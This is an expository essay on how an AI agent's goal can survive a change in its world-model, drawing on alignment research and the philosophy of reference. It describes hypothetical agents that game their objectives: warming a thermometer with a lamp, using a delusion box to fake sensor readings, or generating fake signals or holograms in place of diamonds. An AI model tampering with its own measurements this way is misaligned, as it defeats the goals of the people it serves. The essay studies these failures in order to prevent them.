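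The physicist Percy Bridgman wanted to define the concepts of physics so that no discovery could force physicists to revise them again. Einstein had forced one such revision by showing that their notion of simultaneity depended on an assumption they had never checked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman argued that a concept means no more than the set of operations by which people measure it, a view known as *operationalism*. But on this view, each way of measuring temperature defines a separate concept, and nobody can say that the standard thermometer is wrong, because there is no temperature apart from its readings.

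If "20 degrees" means that the thermometer reads 20, the greenhouse computer can achieve its goal by warming the thermometer with a small lamp while the plants freeze. An operationalist could add "shield the thermometer from lamps" to the measuring procedure. But the only reason to add it is that the lamp makes the reading a bad guide to the temperature of the air, which the definition left out.

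Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, also rejects rewards as a match for human goals. He proposes instead a utility function over the whole history, including the agent's actions. It could give a low score to histories in which the agent interferes with its sensors, even if the readings look good. But every agent maximises some function of this form, such as the one that equals 1 if every action in the history is the one the agent would have taken and 0 otherwise. Saying that a goal is a function of histories therefore doesn't rule out any agent, and the designer still has to find the right function.

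Dewey's proposal is to have the agent learn it. The agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and gives each one a probability based on what it has observed:

value of a history *h* = Σ *P*(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*), where the sum runs over the functions *U* in the pool

A discovery can now change the agent's view of its goal as well as of the world. But someone has to supply the rule *P*(*U* | *h*), which determines what counts as evidence for one goal over another. For a diamond maximiser, the rule would have to specify which experiences are evidence that the goal concerns stones and not pictures of stones.

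### Utility calculated from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent calculate utility from its model of the world. The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history, weighing how well the model fits against how long it is. It then averages the utility over the hidden states *z* that the model considers possible:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

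His first example is a small world with three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, that normally cycle through seven patterns. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that *s* takes the wrong value. The agent can see *s* and *v* but never *r*, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches *r*. It also has a delusion box that replaces the readings of *s* and *v* with values the agent chooses.

The agent can work out that *r* exists. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce a cycle of seven by themselves. When the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the correct step, so something outside the readings must determine its position. Once the agent has this model, it leaves the box off, because fake readings would not change *r* and losing the real ones would make its guesses about *r* worse. In a second example, the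 agent scores by predicting a variable it can see. It averages 0.875 if it watches the real variable and 0.5 if it keeps the box on.

Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The reasoning also depends on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the correct model would no longer need observations, although the box would not raise its score either.

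The larger drawback is the loss of a fixed vocabulary. Hibbard's designer doesn't know in advance what the learned model will contain, so the utility function starts as a description to match against it. In the first example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only if the model has exactly one such variable. In a realistic agent, the description might be a person's name, address and photograph. Hibbard expects the match to change as the agent learns, and accepts that matching may fail, in which case the agent fails too or keeps looking. A bad model can also lead to a bad action without any delusion. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head.

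A goal about observations is always defined, but he argues persuasively that a designer who knew nothing about the environment couldn't choose a sensible one either. Rewards only seem to avoid the problem, because they depend on something in the environment already knowing what the agent should do.

### Whatever causes the pictures

Hibbard's matching is possible because his models consist of named variables with explicit rules connecting them. Arbital suggests using this structure to define diamond as the cause of certain pictures. A designer could show the agent a thousand photographs of diamonds and tell it to make more of whatever caused the photographs. The definition doesn't mention carbon, so discoveries about carbon can't make it obsolete. Some philosophers give a similar account of what scientific terms refer to.

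AIXI can't use such a definition, because its hypotheses are black boxes. The designer has to restrict the hypotheses to a format that shows what causes what. One such format is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its probabilities based on a few other variables at the same or the previous moment. To find the causes of a pixel, one follows the rules backwards. These networks can represent any computer with limited memory, so the restriction loses little generality. But a network might represent the world most efficiently by simulating some other program. Its variables would then be that program's memory cells, and following the rules backwards from a pixel would lead to those cells rather than to a diamond.

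Arbital therefore suggests a richer language, with objects, causal relations and nested categories. The simplest successful model in this language might already contain a category for diamond, perhaps number 803,844. The designer couldn't know the number beforehand but could write a search for the category. For example, the search might look for things made of three kinds of parts, six of each, that are bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent could run the search again each time it revised its model. Nobody has built this language, so we can only guess whether its simplest successful model would contain such a category.

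A readable model also contains too many possible causes for what the agent sees. A lamp lights a stone, the stone scatters the light, a lens focuses it on a chip, and the chip sends a signal to the agent. Changing any of these changes the picture. If the agent takes the signal as the cause, it will generate signals, and the delusion box problem returns. If it takes the light as the cause, it may make holograms. If it picks a cause earlier than the stone, it may collect lamps or jewellers.

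Philosophers of mind call this the problem of *distal content*: what makes a perception about a distant object instead of the light or nerve signals in between? In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske compared perception to a doorbell. People learn from the ring that someone has pressed the button, although the ring depends just as much on the current in the wires. His solution relied on perceptual constancy. A coin looks round from many angles, even though its image in the eye is a different ellipse each time, so the perception corresponds to the coin's shape and not to any one image.

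Critics can answer that the perception still corresponds to a long list of images, one ellipse or another. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske replied that an animal capable of learning can always add new signs of the same object, so there is no fixed list for its perception to be about. A simpler creature's internal states may have no definite content of this kind. For example, some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them to water without oxygen, and nothing in the bacterium settles whether the magnet indicates the direction of the magnetic field or the location of the water.

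A diamond maximiser with a single webcam is in much the same position as the bacterium. If it also learned to recognise diamonds by their hardness and by how they scatter X-rays, it could rule out the webcam's lens and chip as what its goal refers to, since a scratch test uses neither. Extra tests help less in ruling out earlier causes. If one jeweller supplied all the stones, for example, the jeweller is also a common cause of every test result.

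Later philosophers looked at what a perception is for. Ruth Millikan, in "Biosemantics" (1989), argued that a perception's content depends on the systems that use it. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but the signal that triggers the snap is about food, because only food kept the frog's ancestors alive. Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), pointed out that a visual system responds to an object by responding to the light from it, and never the reverse.

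Engineers can use Millikan's approach. If they train an agent to use diamonds for cutting rock, they can rule out the light and the jeweller as what its goal refers to, because neither cuts rock. But cutting rock doesn't distinguish diamond from other equally hard materials. What the goal refers to is only as precise as the purposes that shaped the agent, so a designer who wanted gemstones would have to include uses for which only gemstones will do.

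Arbital also mentions an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that applies to very advanced agents. Suppose an agent can reason about distant superintelligences. One of them could predictably run many simulations of agents in exactly this agent's situation, and the agent couldn't tell from its data whether it was one of the simulated copies. The most probable cause of its diamond pictures might then be the simulator's computer, and the simulator could make that cause anything it liked. No existing system has anything like a reliable theory of distant superintelligences, so this isn't a practical worry for a machine that sorts stones. It is harder to dismiss for an agent like AIXI, which considers every program.

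### Goals about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel trace this vulnerability to the way such agents model themselves, and propose a theory of an agent that treats itself as part of the physical universe. AIXI and its relatives treat the world as something outside them that sends them data. The laws of physics alone don't predict what a particular camera will record, so each hypothesis also needs *bridge rules* that specify where the agent is and how physical states become pixel values. (These differ from the bridge laws between scientific theories.) Bridge rules take many bits to write down. A simulator can feed data straight to its simulated agent, so the simulation hypothesis needs shorter bridge rules and the agent considers it more probable.

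Bridge rules cause other errors too. "All the pixels go black" is a very simple event from the agent's point of view, so a hypothesis in which physics changes when it happens takes only a few extra bits to describe. The agent may therefore take seriously the possibility that covering its camera with a towel would change the laws of physics. A fixed translation from physics into the terms of the goal would have the same weakness. For example, an agent that values paperclips might take seriously the idea that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

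Kosoy and Appel instead define value over computations. Whatever physics turns out to be, a given program has the same output. In simplified form, the theory has four main parts:

- A *computational universe* *y* assigns an output to every program in a finite set. Γ is the set of all such assignments.
- A hypothesis consists of a set Φ of physical states and a joint belief about Γ and Φ. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ.
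- The *bridge transform* takes a hypothesis and works out which facts about programs the physical universe makes manifest. It represents them as a set α, which contains *y* and every other assignment that the physical universe doesn't rule out.
- The *loss function* *L*(*y*, α) measures how bad the result is. It doesn't mention Φ.

As an example, two programs, A and B, each output 0 or 1. The physical world is a calculator that runs A and displays the result. The agent doesn't know what either program outputs, and the display shows 1. The display would change if A's output were different, but not if B's were. The set α therefore contains two assignments, "A gives 1, B gives 0" and "A gives 1, B gives 1". In this sense, the universe runs A but not B. Leaving probabilities aside, the bridge transform allows a set α for a physical state only if every assignment in α is possible together with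 that state under the hypothesis.

The test requires the agent to have a particular kind of uncertainty about programs' outputs. If the agent knew that B outputs 0, the hypothesis would allow no alternative, and B would count as running even if no machine had run it. According to Kosoy, ordinary probabilities have more or less the same effect, making all programs always seem to be running. The theory therefore uses *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the agent considers a set of probability distributions without weighting them. It judges each policy by the worst expected loss over that set. The term "infra-Bayesian" in the theory's name refers to this approach.

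An agent of this kind could switch from a theory of atoms to a theory of quantum fields without losing its goal. It would apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis, discard the physical states, and calculate the loss from what remains. Since the bridge transform finds the agent by checking where the universe runs the agent's source code, the theory doesn't need separate bridge rules and should be less vulnerable to simulators. Kosoy and Appel haven't yet proved that such an agent learns better than its rivals, and their definition of how an agent compares its possible policies is tentative.

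The most awkward cost is the *monotonicity principle*: running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. If *L*(red) is the loss when the universe contains only the red experience, the principle requires

*L*(neither) ≥ *L*(red) ≥ *L*(both), and the same for green

The agent may prefer red to green, but it has to rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one, and rank having neither lowest. The theory includes this principle because the bridge transform can't rule out that the universe runs more programs than the hypothesis shows. A smaller α always passes the test. An agent that found some computations bad, and always planned for the worst case, would therefore have to assume that those computations were running.

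It follows that destroying the universe is the worst possible outcome and that adding a separate world can never do net harm. Most people disagree, because they can imagine a world so full of suffering that its not existing would be better. One commenter suggests that a preference for not existing is a side effect of evolution that a more consistent mind would lack. Kosoy considers the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She writes that every solution she knows involves "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

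The theory also requires the designer to specify which programs the goal is about. Kosoy says it handles ontology identification by asserting that computations are the correct ontology and translating other ontologies into it. For a diamond maximiser, the relevant programs are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. Kosoy and Appel work out a simpler case, Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a fixed rule. Real diamonds are harder, because programmers in 1900, for example, would have simulated classical atoms. A real stone doesn't follow classical physics exactly, so it probably wouldn't count as running their program. A computer running the simulation would count, and the agent might fill the universe with such computers.

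## Can a goal be translated automatically from an old world-model to a new one?

De Blanc's proposal keeps the goal defined in terms of the old ontology and uses a program to work out which old state each new state corresponds to. A programmer would write one utility function for one simple ontology, and software would extend it to a family of others before anyone switched the agent on. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large ontologies. But it is small enough to check by hand, and later mathematics for comparing models has some of the same limits.

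### Two maps and a score

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, which have finitely many hidden states. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each action *x* has a transition matrix *T*ˣ, whose column for a state lists the probability of each next state. A single output matrix *A* has a column for each state that lists the probability of each sensor reading. As before, the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, which have the same actions and sensor readings.

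The program looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it may send a new state to a mixture, such as "half this old state, half that one". As a matrix, φ has a row for each old state and a column for each new state, and every column adds up to 1. The utility of a new state is then the old utility that one would expect after translating it:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*), where the sum runs over the old states *t*

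Mathematicians write this as *U*∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then *U*".

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. He also wants φ to match identical models exactly and nearly identical ones nearly exactly. To make this precise, he borrows *bisimulation* from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can stand in for the other without an observer noticing any difference. So he adds a reverse map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. To predict what action *x* does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply *T*₀ˣ there and translate the result back. In matrix form this is φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to *T*₁ˣ.

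De Blanc measures closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which shows how badly a distribution *Q* does as a substitute for the true distribution *P*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × log₂(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

The divergence is zero if *P* and *Q* agree and infinite if *Q* rules out something that can happen. The order matters. If a coin is fair and *Q* gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If the coin really does land heads 90% of the time and *Q* treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

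Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The two terms on the left score the old model as a stand-in for the new one, on transitions and on sensor readings. The two on the right score the new model as a stand-in for the old one. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The version here follows his text.)

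In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because changing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which isn't symmetric. The paper gives no reason. One advantage is that the divergence heavily penalises a map that treats a real possibility as impossible.

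### The corridor that grew by one square

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end and neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the four squares are (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

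The program starts from random numbers and climbs towards a better score in small steps. It found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, and de Blanc published the best result of ten runs. An eleventh run might have found a better one. This is the published φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
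| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end squares of the new model correspond to the end squares of the old one, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. Multiplying the row of old utilities by the matrix of these correspondences translates the goal into the new model.

| Goal in the old model | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
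| Right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Third square | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) |
| Second square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) |

De Blanc reports only the goal in the top row, and the result agrees with most people's intuition. But this goal is an easy test because the sensor gives a unique reading at the right end, so the designer could have carried the goal over by writing "see the right end". De Blanc wanted a method for goals about hidden states. The third square is a better test of that because the sensor gives the same reading there as at the second square.

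In the old corridor, the third square is both the third from the left and one short of the right end. In the new corridor, these are two different squares. The method gives the highest utility to the fourth square, so it translates the goal as "one short of the right end" rather than "third from the left". Suppose the designer chose the third square because it has a charging socket, three squares from the left wall. The translated goal then sends the agent to the wrong square, and nothing in the old utility function could have prevented this, because (0, 0, 1, 0) contains no information about the socket. De Blanc sees a similar ambiguity in his own example. He allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected.

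The value of 0.496 on the middle square also affects what the agent does. The agent can't stand still except at the ends, so if it adds up its utility at every step, its best plan is to pace between the third and fourth squares. This earns an average of 0.748 per step, compared with 0.5 for pacing between the fourth and fifth. So, by luck, the agent would still spend half its time at the socket.

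The published reverse map shows how much the translation loses. Suppose the agent is in the new middle square and steps right, which takes it to the fourth square for certain. Calculating the same step through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. When translated to the old model and back, the four old squares come back as themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, so for them De Blanc is fair to say that translating from either model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. But the new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

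### A lamp that nobody can see

Adding a lamp in a sealed box to the corridor shows a limit that no better search program could overcome. The lamp is either on or off, and it doesn't affect any sensor reading or where the agent's steps take it. Both the old and the new model include the lamp, and the goal is for it to be on.

Let σ be the matrix that swaps "on" and "off" and leaves everything else alone. Swapping twice changes nothing, so σσ is the identity. Since the lamp makes no difference to movement or readings,

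σ*T*₀ˣσ = *T*₀ˣ for every action *x*, and *A*₀σ = *A*₀

Now take any pair of maps and replace φ with σφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹σ. The parts of the score that test the old model don't change:

(φ⁻¹σ)*T*₀ˣ(σφ) = φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ, and *A*₀(σφ) = *A*₀φ

In the other two parts, the swap only reorders the numbers, so their sums stay the same too. So for every map that translates "on" as "on", there is another with exactly the same score that translates "on" as "off". The program's random starting values determine which one it finds. Averaging the two gives both states of the lamp a utility of one half, so the resulting goal is flat.

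The limit also applies if the agent can affect the lamp. A switch that turns the lamp off when it is on and on when it is off treats the two states alike, so the two maps still tie. If the agent believes that the lamp is off, it will press the switch under one map and leave it alone under the other. Separate on and off buttons would break the tie, because each state could then be identified by the button that produces it. The tie would also break if the agent could open the box, because the models would then predict different readings for a lit lamp and an unlit one. The method therefore fails only when no available action would ever reveal the difference between two states or treat them differently.

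De Blanc's requirement that φ ignore the names of states guarantees this result. A designer could add a rule that "on" must map to "on", but the rule would help only while the new model kept the old label, and an agent that learns its own model has no reason to keep it.

### Maps between decision processes

The corridor translation is a compromise because no exact translation exists. An exact map would have to preserve sensor readings and the results of actions. New square 2 would have to map to old square 2, since each is one step from the left end. Likewise, new square 4 would have to map to old square 3, since each is one step from the right end. Stepping right from square 2 leads to square 3 in both corridors, so new square 3 would have to map to old square 3. But stepping left from new square 4 also leads to new square 3, while stepping left from old square 3 leads to old square 2, so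 new square 3 would also have to map to old square 2. The published φ divides new square 3 almost equally between old squares 2 and 3.

Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where agents learn from rewards, have a theory of exact maps like these. They describe the agent's problem as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states and actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A *homomorphism* maps one process onto another, usually smaller, process. In the simplest version, where the actions stay the same, a map *f* has to meet two conditions for every state *s* and action *a*:

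- the reward for *a* in *f*(*s*) equals the reward for *a* in *s*
- the probability of moving from *f*(*s*) to a state *z* equals the total probability of moving from *s* to any state that *f* sends to *z*

The usual definition, which *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) takes from Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto, also lets the map relabel actions differently in each state. For example, if both ends of the five-square corridor have a reward, the map can fold the corridor in half. The two ends become one state, as do squares 2 and 4, and "left" on one side and "right" on the other both become "towards the end". According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), Ravindran and Barto related the best policies of the folded process to those of the full one. They made the policy for the full process unique by dividing probability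 evenly among actions that the map treats as the same, so in the middle of the corridor the agent would step left or right with equal probability.

A homomorphism preserves rewards and their future consequences but may lose everything else. For example, the folded corridor cannot express the goal "stand at the right end". The definition also assumes that both processes already have rewards, but an agent with a new ontology is still looking for the rewards in the new process. If we keep the condition on transitions but require equal sensor readings instead of equal rewards, any map that qualifies gives a translated goal by de Blanc's rule, *U*∘φ. If no two old states are bisimilar, there is at most one such map, because each new state can match only one old state. The lamp does not meet this condition because its "on" and "off" states are bisimilar, and therefore interchangeable.

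If no exact map exists, one can still measure how far apart two states are. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, trace bisimulation to work on computer systems by David Park and Robin Milner around 1980, and describe *bisimulation metrics*, which replace its yes-or-no verdict with a distance. A common version defines the distance between states *s* and *t* by

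*d*(*s*, *t*) = maxₐ [ | *R*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*t*, *a*) | + γ × *K*(*s*, *t*, *a*) ]

Here *R* is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and *K* measures how much probability must move, and how far under the distance *d*, to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Bisimilar states are at distance zero, and the best achievable values of two states can't differ by more than their distance.

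These metrics offer a check on de Blanc's result that doesn't depend on random starting values. Replace the difference in reward with a penalty of 1 whenever two squares give different sensor readings, and set γ to 0.9. The distance is then the discounted number of different readings under whichever series of steps best exposes the mismatch. These are the distances for the three inner squares:

| | Distance to old square 2 | Distance to old square 3 |
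|---|---|---|
| New square 2 | 4.26 | 5.16 |
| New square 3 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| New square 4 | 5.16 | 4.26 |

Matching each new square to the nearest old one gives the same pattern as the published φ, with an exact tie in the middle. The tie means the matching isn't unique, although the distances are. So the translation of "third square" as "one short of the right end" isn't an artifact of the hill-climbing or the choice of divergence. The distances are also large. Even the old and new right ends are 3.84 apart on a scale that goes up to 10, because an agent could walk to the other end and find that it takes an extra step. The distance between the lit lamp and the unlit one is zero.

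### Causal abstraction

The methods so far compare models by what the agent can do and see. *Causal abstraction* also compares them by what would happen if something changed part of the model directly, including parts that the agent can't reach. The low-level model might describe particles and the high-level model temperatures. Each is a set of variables with equations that determine their values. An *intervention* sets some variables directly, overriding their equations, and lets the others respond. A map τ takes low-level states to high-level states. The basic requirement is that intervening at the low level and then applying τ gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention at the high level.

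If the old ontology is the high-level model and the new one is the low-level model, then a goal *U* defined on the old ontology translates to *U*∘τ, where τ maps low-level states to high-level ones. The difficulty is defining strictly enough when one model is an abstraction of another. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that an earlier definition lets two unrelated models count as abstractions of each other when no interventions are allowed and each model starts from a single fixed setting, because there is then almost nothing to compare. The paper proposes a series of stricter definitions. In most of these, τ determines which high-level intervention corresponds to a low-level one. The strictest, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and calculates each high-level variable from one group.

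One of their examples describes a falling object by its mass, velocity and height at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Setting all three low-level variables determines both energies. Setting the mass alone has no high-level counterpart, because the energies still depend on the velocity and height. An agent with a goal about energy could translate it into a goal about mass, velocity and height, but it couldn't use its old model to predict what changing only the mass would achieve.

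Translation is also difficult when one old value covers two new values with different effects, as "heat" did before Black. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) shows that some effects of the merged value can still be calculated from data on the low-level model. This helps the agent predict what will happen, but not determine which of the two new values the goal was about.

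Every version of causal abstraction preserves the effects of the interventions it covers, but none supplies the map τ. Beckers and Halpern derive the other maps from τ, but someone has to propose τ before it can be tested, and several candidates may pass. In their framework, swapping "on" and "off" in τ also swaps the interventions "turn the lamp on" and "turn the lamp off", so the two routes still give the same result and the swapped τ also passes. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) describes this as normal, since the data are consistent with a whole class of maps unless there is additional structure.

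Most recent work concerns neural networks, where the low-level variables are the network's numerical activations and the high-level model is an algorithm the network might be carrying out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory to concepts spread over many overlapping neurons. They first re-code the activations with a reversible map, then group the re-coded variables. Researchers test a proposed map by running the network on two inputs, copying the part that supposedly represents a concept from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

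Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the re-coding can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions such as that no layer loses information about the input. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story, and the maps passed the test 100% of the time. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, possibly one that has in effect memorised the network, and doesn't guarantee that it would work on new inputs. Even so, passing the test means little unless something restricts the map.

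Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and in the language models these came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained network. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output, but a linear map can still combine it with the direction in the network that controls the verb. Copying the combined feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the verb depended on gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in real models, in a task on grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. A goal attached to one of these features would refer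 to something the network never uses, even though the feature had passed the test.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves when a translation is safe for concepts that each occupy a block of variables. A reversible re-coding preserves every such abstraction if it changes the variables only within each block and then possibly moves them to new positions. Any re-coding that mixes the blocks in another way breaks at least one abstraction. Suppose a model stores two separate on-off facts, and a new version stores the second fact and whether the two differ. No information is lost, but the first fact no longer has its own variable, and setting it now requires looking up the second. The guarantee also assumes that someone updates the record of which block stands for which concept. A designer who knows exactly how the representation changed can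 update the goal to match, but an agent that has replaced its ontology may have no record of the change.

The other result does give a unique map. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), two models agree about everything observable, and each hidden factor has at least one observable that depends on no other factor and responds to it linearly. The values of a factor in one model then convert to its values in the other by

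*z* = α*z*′ + β, with α not zero

and the two models determine α and β uniquely. The conversion is like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, except that α can be negative, so that what counts as "high" in one model is "low" in the other. An agent that had to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees could calculate the right number on its new scale, even if that scale ran backwards. The sealed lamp fails the condition because it has no observable at all. The theorem also requires both models to have the same hidden factors with the same connections between them. It can therefore handle a change of scale, but not a new theory in which heat has become two quantities or carbon atoms have parts.

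## How do scientific terms keep referring when a theory is replaced?

Most of these translation methods need someone to supply a map, or to choose between maps that score equally well. Scientists have replaced their ontologies many times without a search program, and most would say that they study the same atoms and planets as their predecessors. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether this is true. The answer depends on *reference*, the relation between a term and the thing it picks out. An agent with a new model could also use a theory of reference as a rule for rebinding its goal, by working out what an old word now stands for.

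### The same word for different things

In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that successive scientific theories can be *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that the terms of a theory are defined through one another, so their meanings depend on the theory they belong to. After a scientific revolution, scientists keep many of the old words but use them with new meanings, and sometimes for new things. For example, the word "planet" covered the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and Copernicus's astronomy reversed this.

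Suppose an agent has the goal of photographing every planet. In Ptolemy's theory there are seven: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. In Copernicus's theory there are six, and only five bodies count as planets in both. An agent that carried its goal over by matching the label "planet" would not notice that the set of bodies had changed.

Kuhn came to the idea as a graduate student, while trying to understand Aristotle's physics. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he writes that historians reading outdated scientific texts keep finding passages that seem to be nonsense. Aristotle's passages made sense to him once he saw that the word translated as "motion" also covers growth and decay. If an Aristotelian told a machine to prevent all motion in a greenhouse, the machine would have to stop the plants from growing.

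Feyerabend made a similar claim about temperature. He held that the concept in the kinetic theory, which explains heat by molecular motion, is incommensurable with the concept in the older thermodynamics, which doesn't refer to molecules. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent seemed to be an easy case because physicists have a formula that connects the two concepts. Feyerabend could reply that this formula doesn't make them the same concept, but the owner of a greenhouse only needs both concepts to pick out the same rooms as being at 20 degrees.

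That answer relies on separating meaning from reference. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus. As Raatikainen explains, one reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend is that scientists can compare two theories if their terms refer to the same things, even if the meanings have changed. Sources also disagree about how much Kuhn and Feyerabend were claiming. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, says they held that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kuhn repeatedly denied this implication and later limited the thesis to small groups of terms defined through one another. The limited thesis is still a problem for goals, because the planet-photographing agent has a different set of targets after the revolution, whatever one thinks about meaning.

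A term can keep its reference when a theory is replaced only if it referred to something in the first place. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists twelve theories that were once successful even though, by current science, some of their central terms referred to nothing. The list includes the theories of the crystalline spheres in ancient astronomy, the four humours in medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly release), caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the aether (a medium that was supposed to carry light). Laudan was attacking Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd's argument that the success of science would be a miracle unless its terms usually referred to real things.

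The aether is Laudan's best example of something that doesn't exist but was central to a successful theory. Augustin Fresnel's aether theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, and experimenters found it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Laudan also gives examples of unsuccessful theories about things that do exist. Eighteenth-century chemists had an atomic theory, but it worked so badly that most of them abandoned it.

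Twelve chosen examples don't show how often successful theories fail to refer, and the theory of humours is a doubtful example of a successful theory. But even one good case shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee that the terms in an agent's utility function refer to anything. An agent in 1850 with a goal about the aether would have had an excellent theory of light, but its goal would have been about something that doesn't exist.

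### Whatever fills the role

A description can fix what a term refers to. On this approach, "carbon atom" refers to whatever behaves as chemists believe carbon atoms behave. The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a general method, building on work by Frank Ramsey. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, he imagines a detective who explains a murder as the work of three people called X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then "X" refers to Plum.

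*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) sets out the method for any theory that introduces new terms. Applied to a simplified version of the chemistry of 1900, the method has four steps.

1. Write the theory as one sentence, *T*, and separate its new terms from words that people already understand. Here the new terms are "carbon atom" and "oxygen atom". *T* might be: "Diamond and charcoal consist of carbon atoms. A carbon atom attaches to at most four other atoms. When charcoal burns completely, each carbon atom joins two oxygen atoms. A carbon atom weighs three quarters as much as an oxygen atom. Neither has any parts."
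2. Replace each new term with a variable. The result, *T*[*x*, *y*], contains only familiar words such as "charcoal", "burns", "weighs" and "parts".
3. State that something fills these roles: there are an *x* and a *y* such that *T*[*x*, *y*]. Philosophers call this the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory.
4. Define the term by its role:

carbon atom = the *x* that, together with some *y*, forms the only pair for which *T*[*x*, *y*] is true

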